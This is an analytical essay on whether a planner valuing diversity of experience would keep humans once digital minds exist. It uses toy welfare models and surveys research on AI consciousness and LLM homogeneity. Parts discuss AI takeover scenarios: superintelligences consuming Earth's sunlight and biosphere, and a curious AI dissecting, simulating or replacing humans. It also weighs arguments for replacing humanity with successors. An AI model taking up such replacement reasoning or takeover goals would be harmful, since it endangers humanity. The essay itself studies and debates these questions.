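Shiller considers one more property that artificial minds lack by definition: being the product of undirected natural forces. He calls it "ad hoc" to make naturalness a chief virtue. This is a fair criticism of someone who values naturalness only to save humans, but less so of someone who already prefers wild forests to plantations. Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), a short reply to Shiller, denies that humans are fully natural, because they have to learn language and writing. It argues that people have always improved their lives by becoming more artificial. This weakens naturalness as a reason to keep humans, but it doesn't refute Shiller, because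 writing improved human lives without requiring anyone to stop having children.

### An eleventh region

If a defender finds a kind of experience that only biological humans can have, it forms an eleventh region, where a unit of resources spent on humans produces 1 unit of welfare. Digital minds can fill the other ten as efficiently as before.

With 9 units of resources and no humans, further spending on any digital region raises the score at a rate of 10/(1 + 9)², or 0.1. The first spending on humans raises the score at a rate equal to the eleventh region's cap. The planner therefore keeps humans only if that cap is above 0.1, a tenth of an ordinary region's cap. If each human life also added as much welfare to the old human region as to the new one, the threshold would fall to 0.09.

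| Cap of the eleventh region | Best human share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 9.02 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 9.14 |
| 1 | 18% | 9.43 |

The defender doesn't need to be certain that the region exists. A planner who maximises expected value would treat a 20 per cent chance of a region with a cap of 1 the same as a region that is certain to exist and has a cap of 0.2. Even a modest chance that humans have something irreplaceable would give such a planner enough reason to keep some of them.

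But the threshold depends greatly on the budget. With 1 unit of resources it is 2.5, so the planner would give humans nothing even if their region were worth twice as much as any other. With 100 units it is about 0.001. A very rich civilisation might therefore keep humans for the sake of a very small region of experience, though the gain would be small. The defender also needs a reason for the cap other than that it is high enough to save humans.

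### Do duplicate experiences count?

Digital minds can also supply many exact copies of the same experience. Whether those copies add anything depends partly on whether they count as separate experiences. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or only one. He calls the first view *Duplication* and the second *Unification*.

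Bostrom favours Duplication for ethical reasons. If someone copied a brain in severe pain, Unification would imply that they had created no additional pain. The problem is worse in an infinite universe, where every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because each experience would already exist elsewhere.

Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Suppose the background radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1, but far more will measure 2.7, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If identical experiences counted only once, this difference in frequency would disappear. Bostrom adds that, under Unification, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 this evening, when it enters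 a state that has never occurred anywhere else, and stop two minutes later.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff defends Unification with a different thought experiment. Surgeons gradually exchange the matter of two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. If you start as one brain, you never seem to cross the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this may be a puzzle about personal identity, but there could still be two streams of experience throughout.

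Creating more experience by duplication looks surprisingly easy. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a conscious computer lengthwise with a thin layer of insulation. He thinks this creates a second stream of experience, because each half could respond independently if its inputs changed. A total utilitarian would have a strong reason to make such copies. On the Saturation View, the second stream could be real and still add less value.

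Unification rules out that sort of copying but gives humans little protection. A human and an emulation in different surroundings would soon have different experiences, so the human wouldn't become redundant. But digital minds that differ only trivially from each other wouldn't be redundant either, which is MacAskill's objection to this way of counting. A planner who added up welfare could use 9 units of resources to create 90 units of welfare in such minds. All of it would count in full, and the planner would have no reason to give humans anything.

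The Saturation View has its own difficulty with duplicates in other times and places. MacAskill thinks that if perfect replicas of an ancient Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, creating a new form of life would be more valuable than creating another replica. By the same reasoning, past humans might reduce the value of future ones. In the original example, only humans can light the tenth region. If past lives count and had already given that region an intensity of 3, the first spending on new humans would raise the score at a rate of 1/16, or about 0.06, while further spending on digital minds would raise it at a rate of 0.08. The planner would then let humanity die out because enough people had already lived. On soft saturation, though, the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far might hardly count towards the limit.

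If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every region might already be full, and no finite population of humans or AIs would add any value. MacAskill leans towards a version that uses infinitely small quantities, so that new lives still add some value. But a planner would then have to decide whether to keep humans by comparing infinitely small gains.

### Successors that carry human value

Lavazza and Vilaça are more reluctant than Shiller to replace humans. They believe humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to prevent human extinction. But if climate change or incurable viruses made extinction unavoidable, they think people should build humanoid robots to preserve as much of that value as possible.

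In Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal, a robot meant to succeed a particular person would receive that person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, along with character traits drawn from their history. Other robots would combine average human psychology with selected characteristics. Because societies might not agree in time on whom to copy or which traits to keep, a machine-learning algorithm would choose.

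They expect these robots would probably not be conscious, and accept that such successors would preserve only part of what makes a human world valuable. The robots might still behave morally, and might even restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like humans. On the Saturation View, however, robots without experiences would realise none of the landscape of possible experiences unless they created conscious life.

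If the robots were conscious, their variety would depend on whom the algorithm chose. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest favouring people with the richest inner lives, such as writers, or people who have faced much adversity. They also say that the algorithm could create robots with different characteristics that complement each other. These differences would matter more on the Saturation View, since a hundred novelists might have less varied experiences than a novelist, a farmer and a monk. Removing antisocial traits from every successor might also remove some of humanity's variety, though many people would accept that loss.

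In the commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler worries that Lavazza and Vilaça might be accepting extinction as inevitable too quickly. They reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that their approach is compatible with trying to prevent extinction, and that they don't want to risk human life to create posthumans.

In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply to another commentator, Walter Glannon, by citing a study in which ChatGPT-4's behaviour and personality scores closely resembled those of human participants. They infer that artificial successors may not be a categorically different kind of being from humans. But behavioural tests can't show that a machine has the same types of experience as humans, or any experience at all.

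In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that successors could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because humanlike lives would continue after we die. But this too is a reason to want *humanlike* lives to continue, and emulations could provide them.

Lavazza and Vilaça's preference for biological humans is also weaker than their description of successors as a last resort suggests. They value humans for being conscious and rational, and conscious successors could be both. They say that if people could reproduce consciousness artificially, they might consider a major project to replace humanity with successors who would live in a more just and less violent society. Their main ethical worry is who could decide on such a project without universal agreement.

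## How sure can we be that digital minds would be varied and conscious?

The substitution argument depends on digital minds being both varied and conscious. Engineers might be able to build such minds but have no reason to. A planner who follows a diversity rule would have one, but people who simply let AI replace humanity would get whatever minds companies, governments or the AIs themselves found useful.

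### Would anyone build varied minds?

The range of possible digital minds is probably far wider than the human range. A human brain has to grow from an embryo and run on food, and evolution changes it slowly. Engineers could edit a digital mind directly, give it new senses, or merge it with another.

But uniformity would also be cheaper, because a new design needs research and testing, while another copy needs only hardware. MacAskill points out in a draft for Forethought that human societies haven't yet had to choose between variety and uniformity with welfare held equal, because institutions that enforced uniformity have tended to reduce welfare as well. Perfect copying could make uniformity possible without that loss of welfare.

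In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes an economy based on copying emulations of human brains, which he calls "ems". He assumes that ems become cheap before other kinds of AI get even halfway to human ability. Employers can then train one em for a job and copy it a million times. All the copies of one person form a "clan", and Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, Hanson thinks a few hundred to a thousand scanned brains would be enough to create this world, and that each clan might have billions or even trillions of members.

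A thousand people chosen at random could preserve much of human variety. The group would almost certainly include someone with any given trait that occurs in one person in a hundred, but would have only about a 10% chance of including one that occurs in one in 10,000. But employers wouldn't choose at random. Hanson expects them to favour people who are smart, conscientious and agreeable, and who will work perhaps twelve hours a day. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thinks they would go further and mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life.

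Hanson's world would still have some variety. Copies begin to differ as soon as they have separate experiences, and he expects work teams to combine different styles of thinking. He also expects humans to live comfortably on the margins of em society rather than be replaced. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have advanced much faster than brain emulation, so the order of events he predicted now looks unlikely. His forecast is more useful for understanding how easy copying and competition affect a population than for predicting which minds will exist.

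Uniformity among digital minds would make humans much more valuable in the ten-region example. When digital minds fill nine regions, adding humans raises the score from 8.18 to 8.64, about 6 per cent. If competition leaves digital minds in only three regions, giving them all 9 units of resources would score 2.90, while the best plan with humans would score 3.63, a quarter more. With a single digital region, humans would nearly double the score, from 0.99 to 1.83. But these gains depend on digital minds leaving the human region empty, and Hanson's ems, which are copies of people, would fill part of it.

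### How alike are current AI systems?

Current language models give some evidence of what competing developers build. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for the motto of a self-help page, two Qwen models produced the same nine words.

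High similarity scores don't always mean that the ideas are the same, because any two answers to one request share a topic and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas in response to the same request still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, only responses paired at random, which they acknowledge isn't a matched baseline. Even so, their same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the sameness. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish an artificial hivemind, but they don't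 claim to have refuted it.

A simpler test counts exact matches, which avoids the problem of measuring meaning. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95 per cent of those for tools. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. When asked only to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

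Parikh also compared the models with people, using surveys of American undergraduates from around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 shared categories. In the 14 categories with full data, and with one vote per model, the models' answers were as varied as 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for the students. The comparison is imperfect because the students were listing as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only the first. The result also depended on the category. When asked for a country, the students gave more concentrated answers, with 66 per cent naming the United States, where they lived, while the models spread their answers across Japan, France, Canada and others.

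The pattern isn't confined to English. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports that it generally held for 23 models across 13 languages.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, suggest that this sameness has deeper causes than a single training habit, which developers could easily change. They examined two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. Responses were already very similar after the first round of fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, and later rounds made only a modest difference. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on an example that compared time to a sandwich. Asked for a metaphor about time, the model still tended to compare it to a river, and it took five to seven repetitions of such an odd example to change its answer. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning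 mostly reveals and amplifies preferences that a model has already learned from its original training text.

Later training can still make a large difference. Parikh compared two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share the same original training. The newer model's answers were typically about a third as common among other models as the older one's. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the wording of a request reliably made responses more varied. But a request for something unusual can produce a new consensus. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78 per cent of the answers were durian or rambutan.

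None of these studies measures the variety of experience. If current models aren't conscious, they have no experiences to compare. If they are, two models might both answer "oak" while having very different experiences, or give different answers while having similar ones. Similar behaviour matters more directly to the rules that reward different kinds, since a planner could include behaviour in a list of traits. For the Saturation View, the studies are mainly evidence about what developers tend to produce. More than twenty competing laboratories have built systems that give much the same answers, apparently without intending to, so a varied digital population probably won't arise unless someone sets out to create one.

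### Which digital minds would be conscious?

Variety of experience also requires consciousness, meaning that it feels like something to be the system. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports broad agreement among scientists that current AI systems aren't conscious, but much less agreement about why. The reasons matter to a planner because some would rule out consciousness only in today's systems, while others would rule it out in every mind that runs on ordinary computer chips.

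According to *computational functionalism*, the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever material carries it out. Researchers who assume this look for indicators of consciousness, which are features that theories of consciousness treat as important. One example is a "global workspace" that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the conclusion of one such approach, which is that current systems don't appear to be conscious, but engineers might design future ones that satisfy some of the indicators. If computational functionalism is right, an accurate emulation of a conscious brain would be a very strong candidate for consciousness, since it would perform the same computations.

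The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. He thinks people overestimate the chance of conscious AI partly because they associate consciousness with language and intelligence, which are about what a system can do, not what it feels. Digital computation depends on the order of its steps but not on their exact timing, whereas brains may also depend on precise timing, continuous electrical fields and freely diffusing chemicals, which a computer can generally only approximate. Other biological functions, such as metabolism and digestion, require particular materials, so a program can simulate them without carrying them out.

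Seth defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't rule out conscious machines, because he thinks that life needn't be based on carbon and that AI becomes a more plausible candidate for consciousness the more it resembles a brain or a living thing. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If Kleiner is right, engineers might be able to build those properties into machines that aren't alive.

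Resolving the dispute over functionalism wouldn't tell us which machines are conscious. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains, someone can accept computational functionalism and still deny that ordinary digital hardware could support consciousness. It is also possible to reject functionalism and allow that some digital systems are conscious because of how their hardware works. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats it as an empirical question whether living tissue has relevant features that nothing else can reproduce, and recommends judging brain-inspired and analogue chips separately from conventional ones.

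*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Seth, 2026) offers a way to combine these disagreements into a single probability that a system is conscious. It sorts theories into five levels by what consciousness is supposed to depend on: behaviour, computation, the physical pattern of causes inside the system, the workings of an organism, or the organism's relation to its environment. An assessor estimates how likely each level is to be the one that matters, and how likely the system is to qualify at each. The overall probability is the average of the second set of estimates, weighted by the first.

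Suppose two planners agree that an emulation has a 90 per cent chance of being conscious if consciousness depends on computation, and a 5 per cent chance if it depends on the workings of an organism. One planner puts 80 per cent of their credence on computation and 20 per cent on organisms, which gives the emulation a 73 per cent chance. The other puts 40 per cent on computation and 60 per cent on organisms, which gives it 39 per cent. The gap comes only from how likely they think each theory is. For current language models, Chandaria and colleagues obtain figures from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent by varying the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how sensitive the method is, and isn't an estimate of the real uncertainty.

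The theories also lead to very different counts of the kinds of conscious mind. Suppose a digital civilisation has ten designs of mind. Six behave like people but don't perform the computations that functionalists look for. Three perform those computations on conventional chips. The last is an artificial organism whose nervous system performs them too.

| What consciousness requires | Conscious digital designs | Conscious kinds with humans |
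|---|---|---|
| The right behaviour | 10 | 11 |
| The right computations | 4 | 5 |
| A living body as well | 1 | 2 |

Humans are one of eleven conscious kinds if behaviour is enough for consciousness, but one of two if only living things can be conscious. Humans therefore add more to the variety of conscious kinds the more demanding the true theory of consciousness is.

We also don't know how many subjects a single design supports. Chandaria and colleagues report that Chalmers has distinguished several things that a person talking to an AI might be talking to: the model, one hardware instance of it, the thread of a single conversation, or a "virtual instance" that persists across conversations. If one model runs as 1,000 hardware instances and holds a million separate conversations, it might support one subject, 1,000 or a million. Which count is right could greatly change humans' share of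 the population, and so their contribution to Leinster's measures. It would matter less on the Saturation View once similar subjects had nearly filled their region.

### Keeping humans as a hedge

Humans are the least doubtful case of consciousness, because each of us knows that we are conscious and can reasonably infer the same about others with similar brains and bodies. But if Seth is right, every mind on conventional hardware might lack experience, however varied the designs. A replacement population made up of minds without experience would be worth nothing on the Saturation View.

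MacAskill's draft for Forethought considers a similar hedge as an explanation of why people like variety. Since we don't know which things are valuable, a diverse future is more likely to include some that are. He thinks this only partly explains the appeal of variety. But hedging could be a good reason to keep humans even if it doesn't show that variety is good in itself.

The ten-region example shows how much doubt it takes. The best plan with humans scores 8.64 if digital minds are conscious, and humans contribute 0.65 of that. Replacing humans with emulations scores 9.0. Let p be the probability that digital minds are conscious, and suppose that either all of them are or none are. The expected scores are:

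Coexistence: 0.65 + 7.99p

Replacement: 9.0p

Coexistence has the higher expected score if p is below about 64 per cent. The last column of the table shows the share of resources that humans would get if a planner were not limited to these two plans and could divide resources freely between humans, emulations and other digital minds.

| Credence in digital consciousness | Coexistence | Replacement | Best human share |
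|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.45 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 30% | 3.05 | 2.70 | 31% |
| 50% | 4.65 | 4.50 | 20% |
| 80% | 7.04 | 7.20 | 6% |
| 95% | 8.24 | 8.55 | 0 |

If the planner can choose any mix of humans and digital minds, the best choice includes some humans until p, the probability that the emulations are conscious, reaches about 92 per cent. Starting from full replacement, further spending on digital minds raises the expected score at a rate of 0.1p. The first spending on humans raises the score at a rate of 1 if the emulations aren't conscious, but only 0.01 if they are, because conscious emulations already cover the human region. The expected rate for humans is therefore 0.01p + (1 − p), which is higher than 0.1p until p reaches about 92 per cent.

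The argument depends on diminishing returns as well as doubt. A total utilitarian who maximised expected welfare would compare 1 unit of welfare from humans with an expected 10p units from digital minds, and would spend everything on digital minds unless p was below 10 per cent.

The result also depends on digital minds sharing the same doubt. If each region instead had ten digital designs, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of being conscious, a region would be very unlikely to have no conscious minds. Replacement would have an expected score of about 8.0 and the same coexistence plan about 7.7, so the planner would do better to hedge with more digital designs than with humans. In reality, some of the doubt is about particular designs and some is about whether any conventional computer chip can support experience. Digital variety protects against only the first kind.

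A successionist could reduce the shared doubt by building some successors from living tissue or brain-like hardware. On Seth's view, these might be good candidates for consciousness, but we would still be less sure of them than of humans. Other animals are a more serious alternative, because few people doubt that chimpanzees and dogs are conscious. A planner who wanted only to be sure of *some* experience could keep them instead of humans, though humans would still be the surest way to fill the human region.

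Chandaria and colleagues warn that treating unconscious machines as conscious could divert resources from humans and animals, but that treating conscious machines as mere tools could allow suffering on an enormous scale, because people can copy these systems and run them quickly. A planner who kept humans as a hedge would guard against the first mistake, but would still risk the second by mistreating digital minds.

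### Waiting for better evidence

Mistakenly replacing humans would be much harder to correct than mistakenly keeping them. A planner who keeps humans can still replace them after learning that emulations are conscious. But if humans die out and the emulations turn out to feel nothing, no one will be left to benefit from the discovery. The emulations might still insist that they were conscious, since they would behave like the people they copied. They might be able to recreate humans from stored genomes, but would have little reason to try. Extinction would also remove the best test case for theories of consciousness, which researchers check largely against people's reports of their own experience.

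The ability to wait can therefore matter even to a planner who currently favours replacement. Suppose p is 80 per cent, conclusive evidence will arrive in a century, and the planner scores each century separately. Replacing humans now gives an expected score of 7.20 per century. Waiting gives 7.04 for the first century. After that, there is an 80 per cent chance that the planner learns digital minds are conscious and scores 9.0 by replacing humans, and a 20 per cent chance that the planner learns they aren't and scores 0.9 by giving humans everything. The expected score for each later century is therefore 7.38. Compared with replacing humans now, waiting lowers the expected score by 0.16 in the first century and raises it by 0.18 in every later one.

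This argument supports delaying replacement, but not keeping humans permanently. The planner who waits still replaces humanity in four cases out of five. The evidence for replacement might also get stronger as AI improves. Chandaria and colleagues suggest that many indicators of consciousness overlap with features that general intelligence needs, so on some theories more capable systems will be stronger candidates for consciousness. Biological naturalists would expect no such trend unless the systems also became more like living things.

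Evidence about consciousness may never be conclusive, and a rich civilisation would have reason to hedge against even a small doubt. If the planner had 100 units of resources instead of 9, it would keep some humans until p reached about 99.9 per cent. If p were 99 per cent, humans would get about 2 per cent of the resources, which would raise the expected score by only about 0.05 per cent.

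## Is keeping humans worth what it costs?

In the examples so far, humans compete with digital minds for a budget of 9 or 100 units, and they often lose because they take a noticeable share of it. A civilisation that controlled a solar system could keep humans with a tiny share of its resources. Whether this would save them depends on how the civilisation weighs very small losses.

### What replacement has to beat

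Replacing humans with digital minds should be compared with keeping humans alongside them, since building digital minds doesn't require removing humans. If we count kinds of mind again, today's world scores 1, a population of ten digital designs scores 10, and the same ten designs with humans added score 11. Replacement looks most attractive when compared with today's world, but the nine extra points come from building the digital minds.

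The strongest argument for coexistence is that if adding something never lowers the score, a digital population with humans scores at least as high as the same population without them. Replacement can score higher only because humans use resources that the digital minds could have used, or because they interfere with them. The argument works for attribute diversity, and for the Saturation View as long as humans add little suffering. It fails for Leinster's measures, which can be highest when a kind is left out even if keeping it would take no resources, and for any score that averages depth.

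Humans could seriously harm their AI successors. Suppose a digital population is worth 1,000, and humans would add 5 while using resources that could have produced 1. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that humans start a war that destroys everything, that risk lowers the expected value of coexistence by about 10, making replacement better. But if the AIs could eliminate the danger without removing humans, using resources worth 2, coexistence would be ahead by 2. A fair comparison should therefore subtract the value of the fewest resources needed to make humans harmless, which probably falls as AIs become more capable.

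### How much would humans use?

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. This is the area of Earth's disc, which has a radius of about 6.4 million metres, divided by the area of a sphere with a radius of 150 billion metres, Earth's distance from the Sun. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, uses this figure for the share of sunlight lost by leaving a hole in a Dyson shell, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, so that Earth still gets daylight.

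A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farms, forests and cities need much more, but a planner who wanted only to keep people alive wouldn't have to leave the whole planet alone.

The cost of keeping humans may be better measured in the Sun's mass-energy than in sunlight. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that the theoretical limits on a computer's speed and memory grow with its mass-energy. Successors who wanted to build computers out of the Sun would give up a great deal by letting it shine, but they could light Earth artificially instead. Lighting Earth at the present level for a billion years would take about three parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's mass-energy if they could convert mass to light perfectly,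 or about four parts in a trillion if they fused hydrogen.

Leaving Earth to humans would deny successors a much larger share of the inner solar system's rock and metal than of the Sun's light. Earth has about half the mass of the planets and moons in that region, which would matter to successors who wanted solid material close to the Sun. The Sun contains thousands of times Earth's mass in elements heavier than helium, but those are harder to extract.

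Keeping humans would also take a much larger share of the AIs' resources early on, when they have only Earth to work with. *But why would the AI kill us* argues that an indifferent AI would consume the biosphere for its energy. Its author recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. If so, only an AI in a great hurry, or one with few other sources of energy, would have much use for it. An AI that planned further ahead could accept giving up a large share of its resources at first because that share would later become tiny.

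### Why a tiny cost can still decide

Yudkowsky was answering a claim he attributes to e/accs, that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares Earth's share of sunlight with the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault. The same fraction of $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't give you $77 merely because he would have so much left, unless he also wants to. An AI that gave humans no value would likewise do slightly better by also capturing the sunlight that reaches Earth.

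Unlike Yudkowsky's AI, a successionist who values diversity may have a motive to use some resources to keep humans, provided humans add something the successionist values. If they add nothing, for instance because emulations share every attribute that matters to the successionist, then needing even a tiny amount of resources counts against keeping them.

Whether a small contribution is enough to justify keeping humans depends on whether the rule values each extra unit of welfare as much as the last. Let one unit of resources be the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the Sun provides about 2.2 billion units. Suppose humans produce 1 unit of welfare from Earth's sunlight and digital minds would produce 10. Keeping humans then lowers total welfare by 9 units out of about 22 billion. This is a negligible proportion, but at 100 watts each, Earth's sunlight could run about 1.7 quadrillion digital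 minds. A total utilitarian values every unit of welfare equally, and so has no reason to ignore the loss.

The result is very different if value saturates. In the earlier case, there are ten digital regions and an eleventh that only humans can fill. If digital minds share the Sun's output equally among their ten regions, each has an intensity of 2.2 billion, and giving up one unit lowers the total value by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. Giving that unit to humans raises their region's intensity to 1, which brings it to half its cap. Humans are therefore worth keeping if their region's cap is more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of an ordinary region's, so almost any distinctive value would be enough.

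But this assumes that eight billion people are enough to half fill a region. MacAskill suggests that it takes at least 10³⁶ copies, but the Sun's entire output could run only about 4 × 10²⁴ minds at once at 100 watts each. For a very long time, then, a civilisation around one star might treat Earth's sunlight much as a total utilitarian would. A civilisation's wealth protects humans only if it is large compared with the resources needed to fill the regions.

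Humans might not be able to earn their sunlight by trading with AIs. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But this arithmetic assumes that the Sylvanians will go on existing, so it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading with them than by taking their land. To earn their sunlight, humans would have to turn it into something the AIs valued more than whatever the AIs could make with it. Horses once earned their hay by pulling carts, and people slaughtered many of them when cars could do the work.

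So humans can't rely on trade, and the smallness of the cost helps them only if the successors value something that humans provide.

### Would a curious AI keep humans because they are interesting?

Elon Musk thinks curiosity could be that motive. He told Fox News in April 2023 that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Inquirer, *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI*). He made this the safety plan for his company xAI.

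Musk gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that understanding the universe requires increasing both the scale of intelligence and its scope, meaning the number of different types. He argued that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a "very small number" of extra robots, all identical to existing ones, while the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how it might evolve. By this reasoning, replacing humans makes sense only if their resources would otherwise produce something more valuable.

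The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the AI wouldn't be more interested in whatever it could turn humans into, and suggested that it could make a million different varieties of robots. Humans are obviously more interesting than the rocks and identical robots Musk had compared them with, but it is less obvious that they are more interesting than a new kind of mind.

Musk's point about quantity still partly holds under Patel's suggestion. If each of a million varieties got as much energy as Earth receives, together they would use less than 0.05 per cent of the Sun's output, leaving plenty for humans. The Sun's output is about 2.2 billion times what Earth receives, so humans need only be among the 2.2 billion most interesting ways to use Earth's share. They would miss out if the AI could think of 2.2 billion better uses, or if it could divide Earth's share among thousands of small projects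 that were together more interesting than humanity. An AI that can design new minds might well be able to do both.

Scott Alexander had already replied to the 2023 version of the plan in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". A curious AI might find suffering humans as interesting as happy ones and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then switch to simulations, which would take fewer resources than a real society. After a thousand years of studying humans, it might find intelligent lizard-people more interesting and replace us with them. Alexander predicts, partly in jest, that it would eventually take Earth apart to build a giant particle accelerator.

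These cases are imagined, and nobody has evidence of what such an AI would do, but they show the difference between being curious about humans and valuing variety. Curiosity can run out as there is less left to learn. Suppose studying humans teaches the AI 100 units of knowledge in the first century and half as much in each century after that, while another use of Earth would teach it 10 units every century. Keeping humans is the better use for four centuries, but in the fifth it yields only 6.25 units. A planner who valued variety for its own sake would still have a reason to keep humans after learning about them, because a record of human life doesn't replace the way of life itself.

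Musk could answer that humanity will keep producing surprises. But that gives the AI a reason to keep humans only if it wants to know what these particular people will do. If it wants the general principles of intelligent life, rough simulations might be enough and would probably use fewer resources than keeping humans. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that happy, healthy, free humans aren't an especially efficient way to produce truths.

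Rewarding variety might not stop an AI from replacing humans with lizard-people either. If the reward depends on the number of kinds of beings, it stays the same after the swap, and it may rise if the lizard-people have richer or more unusual lives. Alexander also warns that an AI might measure how interesting something is by something like Kolmogorov complexity, and so prefer random noise to people.

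It is also unclear how much of Musk's confidence comes from curiosity. He told Patel that he is "very pro-human", wants people to come along for the ride, and would remind xAI's model Grok to expand human consciousness. If the designers have to add this reminder, they are relying on a direct preference for humans. But Zvi concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seems very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

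An AI might also keep humans because they are useful. In an open letter adapted from one by James Miller and others, Chakrabarti (2025) asks future AIs to spare life on Earth, suggesting that humans may handle information in a way that complements the AIs' own, and that preserving the biosphere may be cheaper than destroying it and later having to resurrect it. If resurrection would cost 50 and there is a 5 per cent chance that the AIs will one day want humans back, they should be willing to pay up to 2.5 to preserve them. But the AIs would pay for resurrection only once, whereas preservation costs something every year. At 1 per century, it would cost more than 2.5 within three centuries. The argument therefore favours keeping humans mainly when doing so is very cheap, or when nobody could really bring them back.

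### Who gets a place on the ark?

Conservationists face a similar choice, since they can't afford to protect every species. The economist Martin Weitzman offered a way to set priorities in *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998). Noah knows that a flood is coming, and his ark has room for only some of the species. Taking a species aboard improves its chance of survival but uses up some of the space. Weitzman derives a formula for ranking the species, which Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains term by term:

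R = (D + U) × ΔP/C

R is the priority of a species. D is its distinctiveness, which might depend on how long ago it split from its nearest relative. U is its direct value, apart from what it adds to diversity. ΔP is how much protection would raise its chance of survival, and C is the cost of that protection.

Separating D from U is useful in an argument about humans. In *What to Preserve*, Weitzman notes that people often say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity when they really mean that it is beautiful or majestic. Many defences of humanity confuse the two in the same way. Someone who argues that people deserve a place because they love each other and write symphonies is appealing to U, and would have the same reason to keep them if every other mind did these things too.

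Suppose humans score 6 for distinctiveness and 2 for direct value. Protecting them raises their chance of survival by 50 percentage points and costs 8, so their priority is (6 + 2) × 0.5 / 8, or 0.5. An obsolete digital design scores 1 on each, but storing it safely raises its chance of survival by 90 percentage points and costs 0.1, so its priority is (1 + 1) × 0.9 / 0.1, or 18. Humans would outrank it only if protecting them cost less than about 0.22.

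Humans could rank low and still be protected. If the budget is 10 and there are ten such designs, protecting them all costs 1, and the remaining 9 is enough for humans. If there are a hundred designs, they use the whole budget. Weitzman wrote about species that already exist, but a planner could also apply the formula to designs that nobody has built, since building one raises its chance of existing from almost zero to almost one. Engineers could then create as many designs that rank above humans as they wanted.

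Weitzman also proves that the best plan is always "extreme", giving as much protection as possible to some species and as little as possible to the rest. By contrast, the best plans on the Saturation View often give humans a modest share of the resources.

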